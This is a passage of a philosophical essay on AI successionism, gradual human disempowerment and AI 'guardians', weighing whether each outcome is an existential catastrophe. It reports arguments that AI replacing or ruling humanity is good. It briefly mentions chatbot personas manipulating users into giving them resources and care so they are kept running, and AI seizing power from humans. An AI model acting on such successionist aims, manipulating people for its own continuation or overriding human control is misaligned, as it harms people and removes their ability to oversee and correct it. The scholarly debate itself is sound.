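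Barnett is drawn to both the utilitarian view and the view that counts only present people. He thinks alignment work is clearly valuable on the second view, because AIs that share our preferences will try to keep us alive. He is less sympathetic to slowing AI down, because present people would have to wait for the benefits of advanced AI, which he expects to be very large, and some would die before receiving them.

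## Humanity is replaced by machines that may deserve to succeed it

In the paperclip case, nobody is left to enjoy what the AI builds. Suppose instead that the machines that replace us are conscious and more capable than we are, and perhaps also happier and kinder. Humans might die out peacefully over several generations, or they might survive but permanently leave every important decision to the machines. Salon (2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving a successor. If humans died out and worthy machines succeeded them, the extinction would be terminal but not final.

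Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Christiano's "good successor" was an AI to which he would hand the universe rather than accept a 10% risk of extinction. Some successionists go further and would welcome the handover even if humans could safely stay in charge. Replacement differs from uploading, in which people copy their minds into computers and hope to survive there. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* draws this distinction in discussing the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the human race should endure. Thiel then talked about uploading, so he may have been hoping to become a digital being rather than be replaced by one.

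### Who has welcomed it, and why

The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. Kulveit's critical essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him as saying he is less alarmed than many people because he considers these machines our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". Parents don't usually think it a tragedy that their children will outlive them and run things afterwards. The comparison is reassuring only if the machines resemble us in whatever makes people glad to have descendants. Humans would also have made the paperclip maximiser, but nobody would call it our child for that reason.

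This idea often comes with a story about evolution. As The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* summarises it, organised systems have evolved ever faster since the Big Bang, computers are also improving ever faster, and the brain is a machine with a finite number of connections, so intelligent machines will eventually replace us. Even if every step is right, this is only a prediction that we will be replaced, not a reason to welcome it.

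In a quarrel with Elon Musk, Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds. This account comes from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, as cited in a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length. Slashdot dates the quarrel to 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out, while Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) dates it to 2015. According to Vox, Page accused Musk of "speciesism", a term philosophers use, on the model of racism, for favouring one's own species as such. The charge has some force against anyone who thinks that a digital mind's suffering doesn't matter. But it doesn't follow that we should hand over the planet, just as believing that strangers matter as much as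 you do doesn't oblige you to give them your house.

The Turing Award-winning computer scientist Richard Sutton likewise compares AIs to children. He asks whether parents would want a button that turned a child off for doing the wrong thing. Price asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA, that most species go extinct, and that wiping out humanity would be OK if we really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could". To apply that condition, we need a standard for judging whether one universe is better than another.

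Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, emerged as a movement in 2022. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and turn it into entropy. He wants to help this process along, and writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". By his standard, taken literally, a paperclip maximiser that used up the galaxy's energy would be a good outcome. Anyone who wants to exclude that result has to value something besides the process, such as the experiences of the minds it produces.

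Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, does describe something of this kind, which he calls a "worthy successor". He has organised symposiums about it, including one in a San Francisco mansion that WIRED reported on in June 2025. The Center for Genetics and Society, which reproduces the opening of that report, gives his definition as an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". At a second symposium, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, he suggested that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it for now but may not be its best carrier. This implies that a worthy successor must be conscious and must be able to spread experience and moral value much further than humans can, including kinds of bliss that we cannot imagine. Few conceivable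 AIs would meet both criteria. In *Martin Rees*, Faggella interviews the British cosmologist of that name. According to the episode's title, Rees holds that we should step aside if the machines are conscious.

Vox reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy attended the New York symposium. Their attendance does not show that they support successionism. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued there for keeping AI as a tool, though Faggella told him that most of the room disagreed. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher at a major AI company said he would not mind if no humans survived, because AI systems have learned from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Price that few people hold such views but that those who do have great influence. This testimony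 comes from dinners and invitation-only events, so it is poor evidence of how common successionism is in the industry.

### Shiller's argument for artificial replacement

Remarks like these are mostly too short to assess as arguments. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, offers a complete one, which runs roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness and love. *Forecast.*
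2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, self-defeating desires and ageing. *Forecast.*
3. The same land, energy and raw materials will support more well-being in artificial creatures than in humans. *Forecast.*
4. Humanity can come to an end at comparatively little cost to the people then living. *Forecast, with a value judgement about what counts as a cost.*
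5. Where we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist. *Value premise.*

Shiller concludes that once such creatures are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and devote humanity's resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. Each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last people would have their artificial offspring for company. He calls replacing ourselves "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but doesn't say that anyone should be barred from having children.

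Suppose the Earth could support either 10 billion humans with a well-being of 60 each, or 30 billion artificial creatures with a well-being of 90 each. Choosing the artificial creatures would raise total well-being from 600 billion to 2,700 billion, and the average from 60 to 90. People who want as much well-being as possible and people who want whoever exists to be as well off as possible should both choose the artificial creatures, so Shiller does not say which group is right.

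The most original part of Shiller's argument is premise 5, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He derives it from a principle he expects readers to hold already, that we should not make future generations much worse off for a comparatively small benefit to ourselves. His example is contributing to global warming for profit. Different policies lead different people to meet and have children, so those who suffer from the warming in 2200 would not have existed if we had acted differently. If their lives are worth living, we have not made *them* worse off. Most of us still think the pollution is wrong, apparently because we chose a future with less well-being over one with more. If that is the reason, Shiller argues, we also have reason to choose more well-being over less when we can improve the future.

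Someone might accept the principle about harm but reject the one about benefit, on the grounds that causing a bad future is worse than merely allowing one. Shiller considers that distinction highly suspect in general. Someone could also argue that we must not lower future well-being but need not raise it. But if the shape of the future depends on what we decide, there may be no fixed baseline for measuring whether we have lowered or raised it. He adds that nearly any policy with lasting effects will harm some future people, so we could hardly adopt any such policy if its benefits did not count in its favor.

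This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a critic can accept that good future lives compensate for bad ones without agreeing that we should make sacrifices to create them. Similarly, a factory's useful products can justify its ordinary risks even though nobody had a duty to build it. But the critic still has to explain what is wrong with the pollution, which is difficult on a strict person-affecting view.

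I expect more readers to object to premise 4. Shiller argues that the last generation need not be lonely or in despair. But if disappointing people's hopes for what will outlast them counts as a harm, billions of people would suffer it. Danaher suggests a partial answer in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. A "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that continue after our own deaths, could help make our lives meaningful, and robots with a mix of human and non-human qualities could provide one. If he is right, some of our hopes would survive our species. But this is a reason to create artificial offspring, and we could do that while still having biological children.

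Shiller raises and answers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection may make a life better. He replies that we can build the right imperfections into the machines, since it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. The second is that medicine might perfect humans instead. He expects it to be easier to build new minds than to repair old ones, and says even perfect humans would need a great deal of food and space. The third is that humans, like pandas, may be worth keeping for the sake of diversity. He thinks designed creatures could be far more varied than we are, and that a token number of humans in small communities would be enough to preserve the species. With this last reply, his proposal no longer requires human extinction, though it still requires that nearly everything go to the machines.

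### Partiality to our own kind

Most parents would refuse to exchange their children for cleverer, kinder and happier ones. They love their own children, and need not think them better than anyone else's. According to the partiality objection, humans may feel the same way about humanity, and a theory on which we should welcome our replacement leaves out something that matters to us. Unlike most objections, this one is compatible with everything successionists claim about how wonderful the machines would be.

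Shiller answers that attachments of this sort lead to well-known biases in favour of our own sex, race or species. Evolution also gave us an urge to hurt our enemies, and we don't think being natural justifies it. The comparison with racism is unfair in one respect, because a parent who prefers her own child doesn't wrong the neighbours' children, whereas a racist usually treats people badly. Partiality is much easier to defend as a reason to keep what we have than as a reason to mistreat others. So it could justify declining to create our replacements, but not enslaving conscious machines once they exist.

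It is also unclear whom partiality covers. Humans ten thousand years from now would be strangers to us, and may be no more like us than the machines would be. Vox makes a related point against simple forms of humanism, that our species has never stopped changing. Farm diets, for example, reshaped our jaws. A defender of partiality can answer that each generation loves the next, so a chain of affection connects us to very distant descendants, and a sudden replacement would break it. On this view, slow change that every generation endorses would be acceptable, but so would machines that people came to love as their children, as Moravec and Sutton expect them to.

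Vox also argues that value is always value *to someone*, and that we are valuable to ourselves. If so, there is no neutral standpoint from which the machines could be worth more than we are. A successionist might reply that the machines would be valuable to themselves too, and that there might be more of them. But concluding that we have a duty to step aside requires adding up value across different beings, which people who argue that we are valuable to ourselves refuse to do.

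According to Vox, the average person would probably find the idea repugnant. If that is right, replacement conflicts with common human values in the sense of what nearly everyone now wants. Whether it conflicts with what people would want after long reflection is less certain. In effect, Shiller argues that reflection could lead us from ordinary concern about climate change to approval of our own extinction. He admits that some readers will instead take his argument as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

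### People who never agreed

Kulveit objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that successionists could get their way mainly by force or trickery. Shiller's ban on force addresses part of this objection. But suppose 99% of the world's 8 billion people agreed to have no children and the other 80 million refused. If each couple who refused had four children who shared their outlook, the group would double every generation and exceed 10 billion after seven. This calculation ignores limits on land and food, but if the machines imposed such limits to keep human numbers down, that would be a kind of force. A purely voluntary extinction therefore requires almost everyone to agree, generation after generation.

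Kulveit also says that people alive today have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might come after them, or to betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here. The claim about future people is hard to defend. If failing to create possible humans wrongs them, failing to create possible machines presumably wrongs them too, and every choice leaves some possible beings uncreated. The objection is stronger when applied to living people, who could be consulted but have not been.

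Even if everyone agreed to let machines replace humanity, that might not be enough to justify it. Kulveit notes that some personas of ChatGPT's 4o model have already persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, though few would want that model to run the future. Later systems will be more persuasive. If humanity one day agrees to step aside after long conversations with AI, we will need some way to tell whether the arguments that persuaded people were sound.

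### Whether the machines would be conscious

Shiller assumes that we can create conscious minds artificially, though he briefly argues for it. Artificial systems increasingly reproduce what neurons do, and if neurons control our behaviour, a machine built in the same way should behave as we do. We credit animals with experiences on similar evidence. He accepts that behaviour might not show whether a machine is conscious, and calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know. But he warns that people who reject his conclusion only on these grounds might have to accept it if we had a better theory of consciousness.

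Machines are much easier to justify as a fallback if humans die out than as a replacement for humans who would otherwise survive. Say that a world of humans is worth 60, and a world of machines is worth 90 if they are conscious and nothing if they are not. If p is the probability that they are conscious, the world of machines is worth 90p on average, so replacing humans is better only if p is above two thirds. Someone who puts p at one half should keep the humans, even while agreeing that conscious machines would be better. But if humans are going to die out whatever we do, the alternative is worth nothing, and any chance that the machines are conscious is a reason to make them, unless they might suffer.

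*Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) argues that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should try to prevent our extinction. It proposes that if runaway climate change or an incurable virus were going to kill us anyway, we should build humanoid robots to preserve what is best in us. The proposal is modelled on Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a robot studies a sick girl so that it can take her place if she dies. A robot would learn one person's voice, memories, tastes and affections by observation, though some could draw on typical or outstanding people instead.

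Lavazza and Vilaça think these robots would have some value even though they would probably not be conscious. The robots could behave morally, even accepting harm for another's sake. They might also restart life from chemicals, or speed up evolution until creatures like us returned. Lavazza and Vilaça conclude that if humanity went extinct and such robots survived, the world would lose only part of its value, and perhaps only for a time.

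There would be too few robots to copy everyone, so somebody would have to decide whom to copy and which traits to keep. They propose leaving these choices to a machine-learning algorithm because they think the choices would be almost impossible to settle by majority vote, though people could vote to adopt the algorithm. They admit that both the data and the designers can be biased. A more serious problem is that an algorithm cannot learn from data how much kindness to trade for toughness until someone defines a flourishing society, and the voters could not agree on a definition.

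The published commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* raises two main doubts about the plan to build robot successors. First, the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction. Second, the plan would fail against one important threat, a rogue superintelligence, which could stop us from building the robots. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of finished robots might hold off such an AI. The commentary replies that if we had friendly systems able to do that, we could presumably use them to save the humans. It still accepts that having no plan for the worst case would be irresponsible.

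The other doubt is whether a world of unconscious robots would be worth anything. Few of us would want extra years of life spent like a sleepwalker, playing brilliant chess or finishing a novel without being aware of any of it, if nobody else would ever consciously read the novel. The commentary compares the robots' world to one in which systems like DeepMind's game-playing AlphaZero keep improving with no one watching. I find this persuasive about the robots' daily lives, but it doesn't address the suggestion that they might one day bring back creatures who can feel, whose lives would have value even for someone who cares only about experience.

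The case is much stronger, according to the commentary, if the successors were conscious. The commentary describes a "benign" extinction, in which the species disappears but each of its members survives as a conscious artificial being. This depends on the theory that a person survives wherever enough of their memories, beliefs and desires continue. On that theory nobody has been replaced, so partiality gives us no reason to object.

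### The successor we would probably get

Shiller assumes that we will be able to make machines that are wise and deeply caring, so a person could accept his whole argument and still oppose every AI project now under way. Kulveit accuses successionists of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which they claim that the successions likely to happen if we do nothing to prevent them are good, then retreat under criticism to the more modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable.

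Lavazza and Vilaça come close to the bold claim when they suggest that a superintelligence that had killed us might count as a "super-successor", because humans had created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and had both good and bad descendants. The commentary objects that in the standard scenarios a powerful tool, typically not conscious, kills us by pursuing a goal in a perverse way, such as giving everyone cancer to find a cure quickly. There is little reason to expect such a system to have the qualities we would want in a successor.

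Faggella's definition avoids this problem, since an AI that nobody would gladly hand the future to is not a worthy successor. But then his view gives him no reason to hurry. Someone who wants the best possible successor should want to examine the candidates, which doesn't fit well with e/acc's wish to build advanced AI as fast as possible. Kulveit, like Christiano, would put the decision off. He would regard a handover that humans chose after becoming much wiser very differently from one that competition had forced on them. A successionist who agreed about the danger of getting it wrong could accept this delay, though it would take longer to build the better world.

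### Kulveit's explanation of why the idea spreads

Kulveit believes successionism is false and dangerous, but he mainly examines it as a set of ideas that spread together because they relieve a mental conflict. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and they also want to think of themselves as good. They may grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread extinction, fear being on the wrong side of history, and have learned that technological progress usually makes life better. Believing that the replacement of humanity is progress resolves all these tensions at once and lets builders see themselves as heroes.

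In his account, nobody needs to design such an ideology, because people recombine ideas already in circulation and the combinations that relieve the most discomfort catch on. Some of these ideas make humanity seem less worth saving, such as the idea that we are cruel or that we ruin the planet. Others raise the standing of AI by borrowing from the fight against racism or by calling machines our children, and others present succession as inevitable. He adds that chatbots may now spread such ideas too, because a chatbot persona that convinces users it is conscious and deserves care is more likely to be kept going.

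One reader of the essay objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that one could write much the same piece about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit agreed that he has some of the same concerns about ideas of doom. An appendix to the essay gives direct counter-arguments, including those about consent and the likely successor. The psychological explanation cannot count against successionism, since a comforting belief may be true.

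Kulveit's account is also hard to test. He expects the tension to be strongest among people closest to the development of advanced AI, and Lanier's and Vox's reports about the industry fit that. But people who work on AI have also spent more time than most thinking about digital minds, so they might have been persuaded by arguments. His account does justify some extra caution from people who would find the view convenient.

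### The same forecast and different risks

The table compares a humanist and a successionist who agree on how likely each outcome is if people build superintelligence. It gives those probabilities and the value each person puts on each outcome. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Outcome | Probability | Humanist's value | Successionist's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans stay in charge | 30% | 100 | 60 |
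| Worthy machines peacefully replace humanity | 50% | 5 | 100 |
| A machine without experience kills everyone | 20% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an existential catastrophe is any outcome closer in value to extinction without a successor than to the best outcome. The humanist puts the risk of catastrophe at 70% and the successionist puts it at 20%, because only the humanist counts replacement as a catastrophe. Building superintelligence has an expected value of 32.5 for the humanist and 68 for the successionist. If both value a world without superintelligence at 50, the humanist would refuse to build it and the successionist would go ahead. More evidence about AI would not reconcile them, because they already agree on the facts.

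Real people come close to this. In *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud, a computer scientist, told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that nobody has yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to be respected once AI is as capable as people. Sutton might well agree, since he told Price he could imagine a time when humans are no longer the most interesting part of the universe. But Duvenaud regards this as an urgent problem and wants to found a research field to solve it.

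The standard definitions of existential catastrophe do not settle whether replacement by machines would be one. Bostrom's 2002 definition refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth. Conscious machines built here would arguably qualify, so their takeover need not count as annihilation. Ord's definition refers to humanity's potential, and a successionist who thinks of the machines as our children will say that they fulfil it.

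A more committed successionist might value permanent human rule at only 10, because it would prevent the best future. Human control then counts as a catastrophe too, which brings this person's estimate of the total risk to 50%. Suppose alignment researchers find a reliable way to keep AI as a tool, which moves ten percentage points of probability from peaceful replacement to human control. The humanist's estimate falls from 70% to 60%, and the committed successionist's rises from 50% to 60%. They would then agree on the figure, although the humanist mostly fears that humans will be replaced and the successionist mostly fears that they will stay in charge.

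## A world without poverty and war that humans no longer govern

In the outcomes discussed so far, humans either died out or gave way to machines. In this one, humans survive and AI ends poverty, disease and war. Everyone has a long and comfortable life, but people no longer have the final say over how the world goes, or no longer need to strive for anything, or both. Nearly everyone wants peace and prosperity as well as some control over their own life, so values that most people share conflict in this outcome.

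The exchange affects four goods. Welfare is how well people's lives go for them, including their health, comfort and happiness. Autonomy is the ability to run your own life by your own judgement. Freedom from domination, an idea associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, means that nobody has the power to interfere with you whenever they like. A slave whose kind master never gives orders may have much welfare and even some autonomy, but he has no freedom from domination, because the master could change his mind at any time. Meaning is the hardest to define, but roughly, a life has meaning when what the person does matters and doesn't just feel as if it does.

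The amount of each good that people keep depends on whether humans stay in charge of the machines, the machines become guardians over humans, or someone alters humans to be content with whatever they have.

### Abundance with humans still in charge

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes a world of plenty in which humans keep control. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks powerful AI could fit a century of scientific progress into five to ten years. Doctors could then cure most mental illness, and ordinary people could be less anxious and have more moments of love, beauty and inspiration. His most ambitious hope for poor countries is economic growth of 20% a year, which he calls a dream scenario and doesn't expect to happen by default. Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. Ten years of such growth would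 raise the African figure to about $12,400, roughly China's level when he wrote.

Amodei doubts that governments will or should turn economic policy over to an AI, even one that could plan a whole economy. He also thinks it would be wrong to force new technology on people who distrust it, although he worries that those who refuse could become an underclass. Yet he imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers" who match or beat the growth that human planners achieved in East Asia. Countries would be free to decline their help. But a government will find it hard to overrule an AI finance minister that has been right for ten years, so it is unclear how much control the government would still have.

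Humans could also keep control without everyone sharing in it. Daily Maverick's review of the essay (2024) highlights the idea of using AI to make the West stronger and scarier than its enemies. People in the winning countries might then have no new ruler, while everyone else lived under those countries' power.

The same review finds little in the essay about what people would do once machines had met all their needs, beyond some faith in human adaptability. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) explores this question by imagining a "solved world", where technology is as advanced as it can be and no practical task requires human effort. People would not need jobs, which he calls shallow redundancy. They would also face deep redundancy, because much of what fills our leisure would lose its point. There is little reason to exercise if a pill keeps you fit, or to go shopping if a machine knows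 your taste better than you do. Even parents might find that a robot looked after their child better than they could.

Bostrom offers several defences against the emptiness this suggests. People could feel great pleasure, which he thinks we should not dismiss as shallow, and their experiences could be rich in beauty and understanding. They could do things for their own sake, or adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they decide to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. Some purposes would also survive because other people want you in particular to do something. A friend may want your company rather than a perfect imitation of it, and some traditions continue only if humans carry them on.

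A golfer's purpose is still optional, whereas patients suffer if a nurse stays at home. Someone who thinks a meaningful life requires being needed will see the solved world as a real loss. But we don't think researchers should hold back a cure so that nurses can keep their purpose, presumably because the patients' health matters more. The loss of necessary work is regrettable, but it is hardly ever a good reason to keep other people poor or ill. One kind of necessary work can also remain, because as long as humans have the final say, they have to decide what to do with all this wealth, and it matters whether they decide well.

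### How control could slip away

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose the final say without any AI trying to take it. Economies, governments and cultures now give people much of what they want, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they all depend on human work. In the United States, about 60% of economic output is paid to workers, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can neglect people entirely. If AI does the work and runs the army, and taxes on AI profits fund governments, this reason to look after people disappears. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that are funded by oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

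Humans could stop governing the world even if nobody wants that outcome. A company that requires human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps humans in command of its army may fall behind its rivals. The obvious remedies can weaken human control further. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people no longer go hungry, but they come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes or labor.

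The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. If the economy grew a thousandfold and humans received 1% of its output, their total income would be ten times what it is today. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, for example because AI companies can outbid them for land and energy. The tenfold income would then buy much less than it would at today's prices.

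Kulveit and colleagues think that even a prosperous world that humans no longer govern would be "an enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends it chooses. They also forecast that people without power may eventually lose their comforts and perhaps their lives. A reader who cares only about welfare can reject the first claim, which is a value judgment, and still be alarmed by the forecast.

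*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while humans gradually lose power. This assumption needs an argument, because progress might stall before humans had lost control if failing institutions disrupted research, chip factories or power supplies.

The suggested remedies include measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of some of them, and building AI delegates to represent people's interests. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps, because the more burdensome a limit is, the stronger the incentive to evade it. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. If they are right, the world Amodei hopes for might not last, even if every AI in it followed its instructions.

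### Guardians who keep the peace

People might also give up power deliberately, for safety. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold point out that humans often treat each other and other animals terribly, so a superintelligence with our moral habits would be dangerous. We should therefore want it to be better than we are, ethically as well as intellectually. But a machine with higher standards may also police us when we fall below them. It might, for instance, stop us from favouring our own tribe over strangers. Price and Vold ask whether we want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo", where the guardians are so skilful that we don't notice the fences.

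In a nearer-term example from Price and Vold, an AI that allocated a health service's resources might be fairer and more efficient than the people who do it now. This would benefit patients and taxpayers, but senior doctors would lose some of their discretion. Price and Vold say that losing a freedom can be progress, as it was with the freedoms to keep slaves, put children to work in factories and smoke in restaurants. However, voters can elect a new legislature to lift a smoking ban. People in the moral zoo would have lost this power to decide together what the rules should be, even if every rule were a good one.

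Price and Vold conclude that if we give machines general intelligence, we will have to give them moral authority too. But a machine can behave well without authority over humans, just as an accountant can be honest without power over her clients. It could refuse to do harm itself without stopping humans from doing it. Such a machine would prevent far fewer wars than one with authority, so people who want guaranteed peace have a reason to grant that authority.

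In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), the guardians go much further. An inventor named Sledge, whose discoveries have led to a devastating war on his planet, builds robots called humanoids. Their directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They end war and crime and take over all the work. They also forbid anything that might injure someone, even driving a car or using dangerous tools. When people are unhappy about this, the humanoids operate on their brains. Sledge tries to destroy them and fails, and after his own operation he is cheerful and no longer remembers why he objected. The main character, Underhill, fears the same operation and hurriedly assures the humanoids that he is perfectly happy.

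The story is a strong argument against a crude idea of welfare. A guardian that counted boredom and frustration as harms would presumably let people drive and do carpentry. Underhill would have more welfare and more autonomy under such a guardian, but he still wouldn't be free from domination, because it could forbid these activities again whenever it judged best.

Some people would lose more than others. A poor farmer under a dictatorship has almost no say in how the world goes and is ruled by someone less kind than the guardians would be, so he might gain in every respect. A citizen of a democracy would lose more. One vote in a large country rarely changes anything, but citizens would lose their shared ability to remove their rulers, which matters mostly when those rulers are bad.

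People may value control for its own sake or only as protection. If they value it only as protection, perfectly reliable AI guardians would make it unnecessary, and the disagreement would be about whether anyone could build them. We can test this by imagining guardians that were certain to stay kind forever and asking whether anything would still be wrong. Some people will say yes, because they think adults should govern themselves even if they do it badly.

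People everywhere may try to control their surroundings, as a defender of human control might point out, but this is weak evidence that humanity would still want control after any amount of reflection. Control over resources helps with almost any aim, so people may want it only as a means. Writers on AI risk expect machines to seek it for the same reason. Someone who wants money for what it will buy acts much like someone who wants it for its own sake, at least until everything is free.

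### Contentment produced by altering people

The humanoids' brain surgery makes people content by changing what they want. Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) presents a more attractive version of this idea. A human spaceship meets two alien species. One eats most of its own conscious children and considers this deeply moral. The other, which the humans call the Super Happy People, has abolished pain and spends much of its time in ecstasy. The Super Happy People are kind, far more advanced than humans, and horrified by both other species. They propose to alter all three species. Humans would no longer feel pain, embarrassment or the misery of unhappy love, and in return each species would take on some of the others' values.

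The humans protest that pain is part of who they are. The Super Happy People answer that human adults may have accepted suffering, but children suffer before they are old enough to accept any philosophy about it. The humans find this hard to answer, because they had just been planning to rescue the other aliens' children from their parents. In one ending, humanity accepts the change. In the other, which Yudkowsky labels the true ending, the crew blow up a star and kill billions of people in its system to cut off the aliens' route to the rest of humanity.

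It's hard to say whose opinion of the change should count. People might rate the altered world 10 out of 100 before the alteration and 95 afterwards. The second score would be good evidence if they had learned something in between, but here the people giving the scores have themselves been altered. An operation that makes people content with anything will also make them content with the operation, so we can't use their approval to judge whether they were right to have it.

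Successful treatment for depression also changes how people feel, and patients are usually glad they had it. The difference seems to be that a patient who has recovered can still be dissatisfied and decide that the treatment was a mistake. Amodei expects AI to help people have better moods and more moments of joy. The same technology could produce either the calm he describes or Sledge's contentment after his operation, depending on who chooses the change and whether the person can still think critically about it afterwards.

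Bostrom notes in *Deep Utopia* that people who could redesign their minds need never feel bored, but their lives might still *be* boring. Someone could watch paint dry for a thousand years without losing interest. A hedonist sees nothing wrong with this, or with Yudkowsky's single experience repeated forever, but others will think both are a waste.

| | Abundance under human control | Guardians | Contentment by alteration |
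|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Large gain | Large gain in safety and wealth, less for people who resent the guardians | As large as possible if welfare is feeling good; doubtful otherwise |
| Autonomy | Gain, because poverty and illness restrict people's choices | Loss, which may be slight or almost total | Loss if people do not choose the change or cannot reconsider it |
| Freedom from domination | Depends on how widely humans share control | Lost, even if the guardians are kind | Lost to whoever controls the alteration |
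| Meaning | Less necessary work, but collective decisions still matter | Less again, because the guardians make those decisions | People feel that their lives have meaning, whether or not they do |

### Which of these worlds would be existential catastrophes

Abundance under human control is close to what most writers hope AI will bring, and as long as it lasts, it is not an existential catastrophe by any of the usual definitions.

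Guardianship is harder to classify. Carlsmith considers disempowerment a catastrophe when it is unintentional, so guardians who seized power would cause one, while guardians whom people knowingly appointed might not. By Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's definition, humanity survives in a moral zoo where people can still make meaningful choices in their private lives, but it arguably does not survive under the humanoids.

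Greaves's formula divides the value an event destroys by the value immediate extinction would destroy. Suppose extinction scores 0 and the future as things stand has an expected value of 60. A judge who cares mainly about welfare might give permanent guardianship 70, an improvement. Another judge, who values self-government highly, might give it 25. That is a loss of 35 out of 60, or 58%, which is a catastrophe on Greaves's 50% threshold but not on her 90% threshold. A third judge, who thinks life under guardians is hardly worth living, might give it 5, which is a loss of 92% and a catastrophe on both thresholds.

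The judge who gives guardianship 25 might give today's conditions, with all their poverty and war, only 10 if they lasted forever. The present is better than that because we can still hope to improve it, and permanent guardianship would end the hope of anything better than 25. The judge can therefore regard a world under guardianship as much happier than ours and also as a catastrophe.

Gradual disempowerment may fit the definitions, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't cover it. His fourth premise requires AI systems that seek power in unintended ways, while in Kulveit and colleagues' account each system may do just what its owner asked. Someone who accepts their forecast and their value premise should therefore add the risk of gradual disempowerment to Carlsmith's estimate.

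If people were altered to be permanently content, a hedonist might rate the outcome close to 100 and call it the best possible future. Most other judges would rate it far lower, and they could not expect the altered people to agree. This outcome resembles Ord's "desired dystopia", a bad future that its inhabitants want. Whether it is a catastrophe depends almost entirely on which theory of welfare is right.

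### Whether we only prefer what we are used to

The present world includes hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty, and wars that kill many thousands every year. A reader in a rich and peaceful country might prefer it to all three of the other worlds, but we should ask whether we would choose it if we weren't already in it.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. One of its examples is a survey of electricity customers in California. Some had a reliable supply and others had a cheaper but unreliable one, and both groups chose among the same six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the unreliable one. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the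 reliable one.

The wording of a choice can have a similar effect. In another experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 of them, 72% preferred it to a gamble. When the same programme was described as one under which 400 people would die, only 22% preferred it. So we should be careful about trusting our reactions to an exchange that one writer describes as the end of war and another as the end of human freedom.

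Bostrom and Ord's test for status quo bias applies to any quantity that could be larger or smaller. If someone thinks that increasing it would be bad, we ask whether decreasing it would be bad too. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present amount is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few amounts have this property, so it would be a coincidence if the present one did, and they should explain why it does. If they can't, we have reason to suspect the bias. Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence, which many people oppose raising but hardly anyone wants to lower.

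We can apply the test to the fear that life would lose its meaning if nobody had to struggle. Almost nobody with this fear would want more poverty and disease so that people had more to struggle against. They then have to explain why today's amount of hardship is the right one, which seems very hard, since hardship was much greater in 1800 and differs enormously between Norway and South Sudan.

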